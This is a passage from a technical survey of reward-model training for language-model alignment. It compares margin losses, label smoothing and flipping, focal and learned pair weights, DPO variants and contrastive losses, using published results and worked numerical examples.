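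In the lower half of the table, the regression model scored 93.0 before any pairwise training. The scaled loss raised that by 0.7 points, the margin loss left it unchanged and the plain loss lowered it by 0.3. Most of the gain from 91.5 to 93.7 therefore came from the ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also tried the scaled loss on pairs derived from those same ratings, starting from the same regression model, and got 92.9, so the directly stated preferences held information that the ratings lacked.

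Differences of about a point may not be reliable, because the team searched three learning rates for each variant, evaluated up to four checkpoints per run on RewardBench itself and reported the best result, without giving repeated runs. They later learned that 42 prompts in their data overlapped with the benchmark. Removing these lowered the best of the seven from 93.7 to 93.3. Putting back the 10% of pairs on which annotators disagreed most lowered it to 92.7, a bigger change than the scaled loss had made to the regression model. For data like this, the results modestly favour the scaled loss, and they favour careful filtering at least as much.

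### Margins without ratings

Most preference datasets don't record how strongly one answer is preferred, so researchers have looked for other ways to set margins. Their methods differ even on whether clear or difficult pairs should get the larger margin.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues emphasize pairs with a clear preference. They use the mean score gap from their ensemble of ten reward models as the margin for a new model. Their printed formula subtracts the margin outside the logarithm, where it is a constant with no gradient, so copying it literally trains a plain pairwise model. The margin must be inside the sigmoid to have the effect they describe. They report that adding it improved accuracy on the full dataset. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the margin alone helped only slightly because the gaps were already wide. It worked much better there when combined with label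 smoothing, which replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one.

An ensemble margin can also be negative, which relaxes the loss. The test-study pair from the audit had a mean of −5.86. Using that mean directly as the margin cuts the size of the gradient at a gap of 0 from 0.5 to about 0.003, which almost removes the pair from training. A mean of −1 cuts it only to 0.27, so mildly suspect labels keep much of their influence.

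Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade pairs from HH-RLHF in four steps. Margins based on these grades raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH-RLHF test set, and from 64.3% to 65.6% on the pairs that GPT-4 had graded. They then proposed using the mean reward gap of the current training batch as the margin, which requires no grades and applies only to pairs whose gap is below that mean.

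This second margin is a threshold shared by all pairs in the batch, which rises as the model's gaps grow, so it doesn't measure how strongly an answer is preferred in any individual pair. It also makes the force drop abruptly at the threshold. If the batch mean is 2, a pair with a gap of 1.9 gets a force of 0.52, while a pair with a gap of 2.1 gets the plain loss and a force of only 0.11. A wrongly labelled pair usually has a gap below the mean, so it gets the stronger force.

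The opposite choice, a larger margin for difficult pairs, appears in the work of Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*. They compute margins afresh in every batch. The first step gives a cost to each combination of a chosen answer i and a rejected answer j, including answers to different prompts:

Cᵢⱼ = γ · Sᵢⱼ + (1 − γ) · (1 − σ(Δᵢⱼ))

Here Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of the two answers, Δᵢⱼ is the difference between their scores, and γ balances the two terms, with 0.5 working best. The cost is high when the representations are similar and the scores are close. The second step solves an optimal transport problem, which spreads an equal amount of mass from each chosen answer over the rejected answers while minimizing the total cost, with a small term that discourages very concentrated plans. The margin for pair i is the cost of moving the mass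 from its chosen answer.

Comparing each answer with the whole batch keeps the margin from depending on a single pair, which may be unusual. However, the definition gives each of the B pairs a share of 1/B, so no margin can exceed 1/B. In a batch of 64, that limit is about 0.016, which leaves the loss almost the same as the plain pairwise loss. An implementation therefore has to rescale the margins for them to have a noticeable effect.

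Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs and compared it with baselines from an earlier paper. On RewardBench, the plain loss scored 64.5 and a fixed margin of 1 scored 66.1. The margin raised the reasoning score from 64.8 to 72.7 but lowered the safety score from 59.9 to 56.8. Their optimal transport model scored 74.1 in their table, although its four category scores average 73.2. It had no lead in a stronger setting, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on the Skywork preference data, where it scored 92.1 compared with 92.5 for Skywork's own reward model of the same size.

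Giving difficult pairs a larger margin could hurt when labels are noisy, because a near tie or a swapped label also looks difficult. Li and colleagues tested this by corrupting 20% of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs. Average accuracy over three test sets was 72.4% with the plain loss, 74.0% with a fixed margin and 76.2% with their difficulty-based margin. Their gain over the plain loss was 8.9 points on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 2.2 on MT-Bench and 0.3 on Unified-Feedback.

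Subjective tasks make strength harder still to grade. Two fans may agree that one line suits a fictional character better without agreeing on how much better. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, built their Act-Adaptive Margin for role-play around the reward model's own ability to write:

m = L_SFT(rejected answer) − L_SFT(chosen answer)

L_SFT is the ordinary next-word prediction loss. The margin is large when this loss is much lower for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. Fang and colleagues treat a large margin as confidence in the label. They also add this loss to the training objective to preserve the model's ability to role-play.

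This margin is sensitive to answer length because the loss, as printed, is a sum over words or word pieces. At a loss of 2 per piece, a rejected answer that is 50 pieces longer adds 100 to the margin. Averaging over length would avoid this. Fang and colleagues report a 13% improvement over the plain Bradley-Terry model in ranking preferences, but their full method also expands the training data with unlabelled dialogues, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the margin.

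### Offsets in DPO, and comparing preferences with each other

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has a reward gap even though it trains no separate reward model. It computes the gap from how far the policy has moved from the starting model:

Δ = λ · [ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) ]

where π is the policy's probability for an answer and π₀ the starting model's. DPO with an offset, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, subtracts a margin from this gap, with a separate reward model supplying its size. Here a margin moves the policy directly. With λ = 0.1 and a margin of 1, the policy meets the margin only when it has raised the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

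Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also applied their three losses to DPO and found little difference between them. On Arena Hard, an automatic test on difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons, with uncertainty of nearly 3 points either way. Their best margin run used λ = 0.001. At that setting, a margin of 3 requires a difference of 3,000 in the log ratios, which training is unlikely to reach on most pairs.

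Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, replace ratings with a simpler question. An annotator sees two preferences, perhaps for different prompts, and says which is stronger. If A beats B by more than C beats D, the gap between C and D becomes the margin for A and B. In their method, DPO-PoP, the loss is

L = −log σ( Δ_strong − Δ_weak )

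with Δ_weak held fixed during the gradient step. Otherwise training could lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. Chittepu and colleagues also clip the margin to a fixed range and compute it from a slowly updated copy of the policy. The same loss could train a reward model, but their experiments cover only DPO.

The choice of which preferences to compare matters a great deal. "Iterative" sampling makes every preference the stronger one in the same number of comparisons. Random sampling pairs preferences by chance, so strong preferences are the stronger one more often and gain extra weight. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, first with comparisons derived from the dataset's scores and then with comparisons by GPT-4.1-mini on 5,000 pairs. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly, and the win rate is against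 plain DPO.

| DPO version | Accuracy, full data | Win rate, full data | Accuracy, 5,000 pairs | Win rate, 5,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – | 62.8% | – |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| Scaled by scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | – | – |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 62.2% |

Iterative sampling ranked pairs most accurately on the full data but did not lead to the best answers. It gained almost 9 points of accuracy by getting more of the weak preferences right, though it got fewer of the strong ones right. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfits to weak, noisy comparisons. Their theoretical bound on errors for new data grows with the sum of 1/m² over the training pairs, where m is a pair's margin, so a pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 times as much to the sum as a pair with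 a margin of 1.

The table also reverses the order found on HelpSteer2-Preference. Here, multiplying by strength (the scaled version) gave slightly better ranking, but subtracting it (the margin version) gave clearly better answers. Some of that lead may come from the judge, UltraRM, a reward model that was trained on UltraFeedback and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of the prompts in a check. On AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge and corrects for length, the margin version still led, but by much less. It won 12.4% against 11.0% for the scaled version, with uncertainties of 0.7 and 0.8 points. Developers could reasonably choose one loss for a reward model used for ranking and another for training a policy directly.

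### Ordinal rewards

A margin tells the model how far apart two answers should be, but never that both are poor. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents a model that gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, which it reads from the language model's probabilities for those nine digits. The chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is strictly higher:

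P(chosen beats rejected) = Σₛ p⁺(s) · Σₜ₍ₜ<ₛ₎ p⁻(t)

Suppose the chosen answer has a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5, and the rejected answer is equally likely to get a 5 or a 3. The chosen answer wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of a tie at 5, which counts against the model. For policy training, the reward is the average rating, here 6.2 for the chosen answer and 4 for the rejected one. The gap between two ratings can't exceed 8, so the model can't keep lowering its loss by widening it. A wide distribution indicates uncertainty about the rating.

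To capture preference strength, annotators also label each answer good, normal or bad. Training then concentrates probability on ratings 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. An earlier version only required each answer to fall in its region, which gave no incentive to separate answers further once they were there. The final method, Region Flooding Tuning, extends the permitted regions to restore that incentive. Training can mix pairs with and without quality labels.

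On role-play data, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly with the plain loss, 71.0% with a margin, 71.3% with ordinal ratings, and 72.1% with both ordinal ratings and quality labels. After general-domain data was added, the figures were 73.8%, 75.3%, 74.4% and 75.8%, so ordinal ratings alone did worse than the margin. Quality labels helped more when the model had to rank a good answer first among five to ten candidates, which it did for 55.8% of questions with the labels and 53.4% with the margin. On RewardBench, however, the labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 91.3 to 88.9, which the paper attributes to coarse AI annotation.

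The strongest argument for ordinal rewards is that their scores have a fixed meaning. Expected calibration error is the average distance between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 26.7% for the untrained language model, 10.6% for the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model, and 5.2% for the ordinal model with quality labels. That test used the three quality levels and included no Bradley-Terry model, so the size of the advantage over using a margin is unknown.

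### Signs of a badly set margin

A margin is in the same units as the score, and training on pairs doesn't fix the scale of those units in advance. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' best reward model scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.7. Margins of 1 to 3 may be trivial on that scale but are very large for a model whose score gaps rarely exceed 1. A sensible start is to train a plain pairwise model, measure its typical score gap on held-out pairs for each grade of preference, and set the margins near those values.

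If the margin m is far too large, the loss is roughly m − Δ, where Δ is the reward gap, and its gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude close to 1 on every pair. Training then pushes correctly ranked pairs apart almost as hard as it corrects wrongly ranked ones. The training loss stays high even though the model ranks most pairs correctly. For example, a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 1 has a loss of 2.13, about three times the 0.69 of a plain model before training. Reward gaps keep growing while pairwise accuracy on held-out data stays flat. The problem can also show up in a calibration check. For pairs with a gap near 2, the model's ranking should match the human choice about 88% of the time, and a rate of 70% means that the gaps are inflated. If the margin is far too small, the accuracy and gaps follow those of the plain model.

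Margins that a model computes from its own reward gaps can fail more abruptly, because a larger gap raises the margin, which then requires a still larger gap. Chittepu and colleagues saw the loss fluctuate rapidly without clipping, and they warn that it can explode.

Noisy labels cause a slower failure. In the HH-RLHF experiments of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, the plain and margin models improved on the original validation labels until about step 4,500 and then declined. On validation data relabelled by GPT-4, their accuracy fluctuated throughout, while models trained on flipped or softened labels stayed steady. When the team trained policies without a KL penalty, the policy's divergence from its starting point rose sharply late in training under the plain and margin models, but grew at a constant rate under the models trained on flipped or softened labels.

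## Weighting pairs by reliability, difficulty and relevance

Developers may weight pairs for reasons other than preference strength. They may doubt a label, want training to concentrate on pairs the model still gets wrong, or need a model for legal questions when most of the data is small talk. These aims can conflict. If a pair about a legal clause has the wrong label, a rule based on reliability lowers its weight, while rules based on difficulty or topic raise it.

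### Flipping and smoothing labels

When an audit finds that a label is probably wrong, the simplest repair is to swap the chosen and rejected answers. If Δ still stands for the reward gap under the original label, the loss becomes

flipped loss = −log σ(−Δ)

Label smoothing hedges between the two versions:

smoothed loss = −(1 − α) · log σ(Δ) − α · log σ(−Δ)

Here α is the assumed chance that the label is wrong. Setting α to 0 gives the plain loss and setting it to 1 flips the label. The derivative with respect to the gap is σ(Δ) − (1 − α), which is zero at

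Δ = log( (1 − α) / α )

With α = 0.1, the score gap that minimises the smoothed loss is log 9, or 2.20. The plain loss keeps widening the gap for a pair with a single vote, whereas the smoothed loss narrows it once it exceeds 2.20. The smoothed loss also can't fall below 0.325, so memorising easy pairs no longer drives the training loss to zero.

Smoothing every label equally offers little protection against a wrong one. The smoothed loss pushes a pair's reward gap Δ upward with strength σ(−Δ) − α, so smoothing subtracts the same small amount for every pair. With α = 0.1 and a gap of −5, where the model confidently contradicts the label, the strength drops only from 0.993 to 0.893. Christiano and colleagues' assumption that 10% of answers are random protects far better, because it puts the error rate inside the logarithm. To reduce the influence of wrong labels by smoothing, a developer needs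 a larger α on the suspect pairs, which requires some evidence of which pairs are suspect.

### What cleaner labels did for the policy

In January 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues used the mean gap from their ten reward models to judge how reliable each label was. They compared the plain loss on HH-RLHF with four alternatives: flipping suspect labels, adding a margin, doing both, and combining a margin with smoothing on pairs whose mean gap was negative. They tested each reward model on three validation sets: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs on which the two agreed.

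The margin-only model helps separate the effects because it was as unstable as the plain model, while the three models with flipped or smoothed labels stayed steady. But before their accuracy declined, the two unstable models scored best on the original labels, so a developer who checked only those scores would have chosen one of them.

The results split the same way when the team trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and no KL penalty. Cleaning the labels steadied the policy's divergence from the starting model. It also kept perplexity, a measure of how improbable the generated text is, fairly steady late in training, whereas perplexity fluctuated with the plain and margin-only reward models.

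GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' answers. On aggressive prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data, the policies trained with the four alternatives all clearly beat the one trained with the plain reward model. The gains were smaller on 100 prompts that tested helpfulness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues suspect that labels on harmful prompts are especially noisy, so cleaning them would help more. But the margin-only policy also improved on harmful prompts, so cleaning can't explain all of the improvement. There is stronger evidence that cleaning improves stability, though two of the three validation sets used to test this depend on GPT-4's judgement.

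### Why hard pairs and wrong labels look alike

Focal weighting comes from object detection in images. It reduces the loss on examples that the model already handles well. With p = σ(Δ), the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, the loss is

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

Setting the exponent γ to 0 restores the plain loss. With γ = 2, a pair with a gap of −2 gets a weight of 0.776 and a pair with a gap of 2 gets 0.014, a ratio of about 55. The ratio between their gradients is about 221, which includes the effect of the weight changing with the gap. Under the plain loss, that ratio is about 7.

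The table compares the forces under the different losses. A positive force pushes the scores apart in the direction of the label.

| Reward gap Δ | Plain | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | 10% random answers | Focal, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.112 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.298 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 0.601 | 1.077 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 1.046 |

Focal weighting gives the pair at −5 a large weight, which helps if the label is correct but pushes the model just as strongly towards the mistake if the annotator clicked the wrong button. The assumption of random answers gives the pair almost no weight in either case, so the model learns little from it even when the label is correct. A rule based only on the gap cannot distinguish the two cases.

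The damage from focal weighting depends on how many labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are reversed in a group of similar pairs that the model can't distinguish, the plain loss settles at a gap of 2.20, which corresponds to a 90% preference. Focal loss with γ = 2 settles at about 0.82, or 69%. The ranking is still correct, but the predicted preference is far weaker than the data warrant. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs may instead learn the wrong labels. It is therefore safer to audit the low-gap pairs before turning on focal weighting.

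Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, combine a milder focal term with a weight for preference strength:

L = −w · (1 − p)^γ · log p

The weight w grows with the square root of the stated strength. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, the weights would be 1, 1.41 and 1.73, rising more slowly than under the scaled loss. The exponent γ ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 depending on the model, and p is computed from the gap divided by 1.2 or 1.3. With these settings, a pair at a gap of −2 gets only about 2.3 to 4 times the focal weight of a pair at a gap of 2.

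Miao and colleagues trained on about 40,500 pairs from HelpSteer3 and tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 71.1, compared with 67.3 for the same language model with a conventional scoring layer. Both models trained with the same loss, so the loss weights don't explain the gain. It comes from extra layers that refine the internal states and from a router that mixes three ways of summarising them. The ablations also vary these parts but not the loss, so the paper doesn't test whether combining focal and strength weights helps.

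### More weight for clear pairs in offline training

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, favour the pairs that focal weighting tends to play down. In offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs, a separate reward model can supply a weight for each pair:

weighted loss = Rᵃ · (the policy's loss on the pair)

R is the separate model's reward gap, and a is an exponent between 0 and 1. If one pair has R = 4 and another has R = 0.25, the clearer pair counts 16 times as much with a = 1 and 4 times as much with a = 0.5. This weighting follows the same idea as the scaled loss but uses an estimate instead of the annotator's grade.

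When the reward model disagrees with a human label, R is negative. The weight then reverses the training signal if a = 1 and is undefined if a = 0.5, so an implementation needs a rule for such pairs. R also depends on two scores that the reward model computes separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of model that reads both answers together and predicts the difference. Extra loss terms push its output towards zero when the answers are identical and towards the opposite sign when they are swapped.

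The team trained Alpaca-7B on a helpful-and-harmless dataset, once with plain DPO and once with DPO weighted by the ordinary reward model. The two runs differed only in the weights. On a reward model not used in that training, the initial model averaged −1.068, plain DPO −1.010 and weighted DPO −0.961, so weighting nearly doubled the small gain from plain DPO.

The results are less encouraging for RRHF, which combines a ranking loss with imitation of preferred answers. With beam search, the initial policy scored 0.200 on the outside reward model, the RRHF policy 0.017 and the best weighted version 0.146. Weighting reversed most of the drop in score after training, but not all of it. Weights also change the average size of the ranking loss relative to the imitation loss, so a fair test for RRHF would rescale the weights to average 1.

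### Learning weights from a target set

A pair can have a correct label and a clear winner yet teach little about the intended use. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn weights from a small, trusted set of pairs that represents that use. Their procedure repeats a loop:

1. Start with a weight of 1 on every training pair.
2. Train the reward model for part of a run, often a tenth, using the weighted Bradley-Terry loss.
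3. Measure its loss on the target set.
4. Calculate how that loss would change if each pair's weight had been slightly higher. This derivative is called a metagradient.
5. Raise the weights that would lower the target loss, lower those that would increase it, and replace negative weights with zero.
6. Continue training with the new weights. At the end of the run, reset the model but keep the weights, and begin again.

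After a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the metagradient for pair i has a simple form:

∂L_target / ∂wᵢ = −(learning rate) · ∇L_target · ∇Lᵢ

If training on the pair moves the parameters in a direction that also helps on the target set, the dot product of the two gradients is positive and the pair's weight rises. Measuring over a longer stretch of training also captures how an early pair changes what the model learns from later ones. Driss and colleagues found that the method performed much worse when they measured only over very short stretches.

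The training data consisted of 155,577 human votes from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbot answers. One target set contained science, maths and coding pairs, with 6,796 for learning the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The reward model had half a billion parameters. The comparison methods scored each training pair by its estimated effect on the target and kept only the best ones. Learned weights gave a test loss of 0.578, which was 15% lower than with equal weights. TRAK, the strongest of the selection methods, reached 0.619.

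In a separate experiment on the same domain, the loss fell from 0.6631 with equal weights to 0.5572. A model that gives every pair a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693, so the equally weighted model was only slightly better than guessing. Some of the improvement may come from less overconfident score gaps rather than better ranking, because both lower the loss.

The learned weights have an advantage over equal weights because they draw on thousands of target pairs that the baseline never sees. Driss and colleagues checked the effect of this extra data by dividing a fixed supply of target pairs in different ways. Using 250 pairs to learn weights and adding the rest to the training data gave a lower test loss than training on all of them, for every amount they tried. This suggests that the weighting itself helps and that a developer can use it without giving up much good data.

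Other experiments used 3,000 expert-level Arena pairs as the target and mixed doubtful data into the training set. The team first added 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bots or adversarial activity. These examples did the most harm when there were few human votes, and learned weights undid the harm in almost all cases. The team also had Gemini 3 Flash relabel Arena pairs, and its labels matched the human vote 68% of the time. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones did not beat the human labels alone when all pairs had equal weight, but the mixture gave the best result with learned weights.

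Individual weights don't extend to new pairs, but a small formula can compute a weight from numerical representations of the prompt and the two answers. The formula has 4,609 parameters and performed about as well as individual weights on about 45,000 pairs. Weights learned on the half-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The formula still helped on the full Arena set, which included pairs it wasn't trained on.

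Driss and colleagues also chose weights using a ranking objective instead of a loss on pairs. Arena records which language model wrote each answer, so they could look for weights that made the reward model's average scores rank those language models as humans do. The rank correlation with the human ranking, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.541 with equal weights to 0.625. Training the reward model directly on the ranking objective gave only 0.325, so the objective worked better for choosing the weights in Bradley-Terry training than as a replacement for it. These experiments tested only reward models, so they don't show whether a policy would improve.

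### Weighting against length and formatting

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) use weights to make a reward model rely less on surface cues. They measure this reliance with RM-Bench, which rewrites each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct answer has the richer style on Easy pairs, the styles match on Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style on Hard pairs. A model that gives higher scores to long, formatted answers therefore does well on Easy pairs and badly on Hard ones.

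The method begins with a plain reward model, here Gemma 2 9B trained on 74,508 Skywork pairs. Noisy gradient steps then produce many slightly different versions of it that still fit the training data. For each version, the team records the loss on every training pair and on each RM-Bench split. The susceptibility of a split to a pair is

χ = −Cov( loss on the split, loss on the pair − average training loss )

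where Cov is the covariance across the versions. If the versions that do better on a pair also tend to do better on the Hard split, χ is negative. Giving that pair more weight should then lower the Hard loss.

The team next specifies how it wants the losses to change. One target was (2, −1, −2) for Easy, Normal and Hard, meaning a higher Easy loss and lower Normal and Hard losses. Multiplying the target by the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility table gives the weight changes with the smallest sum of squares that should produce it. This calculation is a linear approximation, and the actual weight changes are large enough to make it less accurate, so the team tunes their size. It then trains a new model with the resulting weights.

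About 5.3% of the weights were negative. For these pairs, Wang, Donoway and Murfet swap the two answers and use the weight's absolute value. The original labels may be correct, so the swap should not be read as fixing bad labels. It also produces a larger gradient than the formula prescribes. At a reward gap of 2, a weight of −0.5 should give a gradient of 0.06 towards closing the gap, but the swapped pair gives 0.44.

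The results are average percentage accuracies over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark. The detailed target has goals for each difficulty level in five prompt categories.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Simple target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

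With the simple target, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on the Hard split, fell by 14.0 on Easy, and fell slightly on Normal, where style gives no help. The model became less dependent on style but no better at judging content. In chat, Easy and Hard accuracy ended almost equal, at 65.5% and 65.9%, while on code the weights had almost no effect.

Length alone doesn't explain the weights. A rule based only on the difference in word count raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% in a single run, but it cut Easy accuracy to 46.3% and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did not tune this rule, so a gentler version might do better. They also used the test benchmarks to develop their own method, taking its targets from RM-Bench and using RewardBench 2 to guide the choice of settings.

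The weights transferred well within the Gemma family, adding 16.0 points on Hard pairs for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 for the 27-billion-parameter model. They added only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights matters because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA B200 chips, not counting retraining.

### Detecting harmful weights

A few pairs can dominate training even in a large dataset. A common check is the effective number of pairs:

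n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With equal weights, the effective number of pairs equals the actual number. Suppose a dataset has 900 pairs with a reward gap of 2 and 100 with a gap of −2. Focal weighting with γ = 2 reduces the effective number from 1,000 to about 135. If many of the 100 pairs with negative gaps are mislabelled, most of the training signal is wrong.

The effective number of pairs can stay high while a rare but important kind of pair loses most of its weight. For the simple target in the Gemma experiment, the mean and spread of the weights imply an effective number of about three-quarters of the dataset. Yet Easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. These pairs had an average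 weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and more than a quarter had swapped labels. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the loss of accuracy from 44.1 points to 13.3 without reducing the gain on Hard pairs. Averaging the weights by source, topic and type of answer would reveal such a group before training.

Selection can distort the data in the same way. When Driss and colleagues kept only the 10% of pairs scored highest by a method called TracIn, the shorter answer won in 80.6% of them, compared with 40.3% in the full set. The test loss rose to 1.739, which was far worse than guessing.

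Weights can also overfit the target set. With all 155,577 Arena pairs and the expert target, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later ones overfitted the target. A developer can tell when to stop by checking a second set of target pairs held out from the weight calculation, but also needs results from other tasks to detect worse performance there. The detailed target for Gemma preserved accuracy on the harmless requests and raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points, but the RewardBench 2 score still fell by 4.3 points.

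## Contrastive losses and contrastive rewards

Margins and weights change how strongly a preference pair affects the reward model's scores, but each comparison is still between one chosen and one rejected answer. Contrastive methods add further comparisons. A developer can put several rejected answers into one loss, compare the reward model's internal representations of different texts, or measure the reward against baseline answers while the policy trains. These techniques have little in common beyond the name "contrastive", and success with one is no evidence that another will work.

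### Several rejected answers in one loss

A contrastive loss pulls an example towards a "positive" and away from one or more "negatives". The Bradley-Terry loss already has this form, with a single negative:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) = −log [ e^(r⁺) / ( e^(r⁺) + e^(r⁻) ) ]

The fraction on the right is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Nothing limits the list to two. With several rejected answers to the same prompt, the loss becomes

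L = −log [ e^(r⁺) / ( e^(r⁺) + Σⱼ e^(rⱼ⁻) ) ] = log( 1 + Σⱼ e^(−Δⱼ) )

where Δⱼ is the reward gap to the j-th rejected answer. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 and three rejected answers score 1, 0 and −1. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 0.368 + 0.135 + 0.050 = 0.553, and the loss is log 1.553, or 0.44.

The softmax gives the chosen answer a probability of 64% and the others 24%, 9% and 3%. The gradient on each rejected score equals that answer's probability, so the closest rival gets two-thirds of the downward push. If the chosen answer scores far below all three rivals, averaging the loss over separate pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, pushes the three down about equally, while the softmax mostly pushes down the highest-scoring one.

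This loss ignores the order of the rejected answers. A developer with a full ranking can use the Plackett-Luce model, the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings. It repeats the softmax, first picking the best of four answers, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In the example, the three losses are 0.44, 0.41 and 0.31.

The negatives can also come from other prompts. *Syntriever* (2025), which trains a model to find documents for a query, combines a language model's preferences with irrelevant documents from the same training batch. This loss worked reliably across datasets, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss sometimes did poorly. Search models often retrieve off-topic documents, and the extra negatives train the model to avoid this. They probably matter less for a reward model, which can reject a recipe as an answer to a tax question by topic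 alone and learns little from doing so.

*STAIF* (2026) trains a policy on complex instructions with several negatives instead of one and reports better results. It explains the gain by showing that its loss equals InfoNCE, a contrastive loss that maximises a lower bound on the information shared by an instruction and its correct answer. That bound assumes the negatives are unrelated to the instruction, but rejected answers in preference data usually respond to the same prompt as the correct answer. The bound is therefore a weak explanation, although the experimental result does not depend on it.

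When every answer has a numerical rating, a developer doesn't have to pick a single winner. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) converts the ratings into target shares with a softmax and trains the policy to match them. At a temperature of 1, ratings of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give targets of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. With two answers and a temperature close to 0, the targets approach 1 and 0, and the loss approaches the pairwise loss.

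The same work has a second loss, NCA, that treats every answer separately:

L = −Σᵢ sᵢ · log σ(rᵢ) − (1/K) · Σᵢ log σ(−rᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the target share of answer i, K is the number of answers, and rᵢ is the policy's own reward, computed from log ratios as in DPO. Setting the derivative to zero gives rᵢ = log(K · sᵢ). In the example, the optimal scores are 0.95, −0.05, −1.05 and −2.05. The gaps between them match the gaps between the ratings, but their level is now fixed too, because an answer with exactly an average share must score 0. That level is still relative to the other answers, so four poor answers rated −8, −9, −10 and −11 would get the same scores.

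### Contrastive losses on representations

A plain reward model usually computes its score as v · h, where h is the network's internal state at the last token and v is a learned vector. The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's state is −σ(−Δ) · v, and the gradient for the rejected answer's state has the opposite sign. The loss therefore directly moves both states only along v, in a space that typically has thousands of dimensions. It also does not directly train the outputs at earlier tokens, which the standard recipe discards, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out. A contrastive loss on representations can act on the whole state, or on states earlier in the text.

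In January 2024, Wang, Zheng and colleagues plotted the internal states of a reward model trained on HH-RLHF and found that chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily. They tried to separate the two groups by adding a contrastive loss, weighted by β, to the reward loss, and tested two existing methods for doing this.

SimCSE, originally a method for learning sentence representations, passes each text through the network twice. Dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network, makes the two resulting states h and h′ slightly different. The loss for text i is

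L_con = −log [ e^(sim(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sim(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity, τ is a temperature and j runs over all texts in the batch. This is the softmax from before, with the text's own second copy in the place of the chosen answer. At τ = 0.1, a difference of 0.2 in similarity counts as much as a reward gap of 2.

This loss does not use preference labels. A text's only positive is its own copy, and its negatives include other good answers as well as the rejected answer it was paired with. SimCSE spreads the answers apart, and the reward loss determines which of them score higher. Any benefit must be indirect, from giving the scoring layer more distinct features.

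SwAV, a method from image recognition, learns a set of reference points called prototypes instead of comparing every text with every other. It assigns each copy of a text to these prototypes in varying degrees. The network then predicts each copy's assignment from the other copy's state. If both states carry the same information, both predictions are easy.

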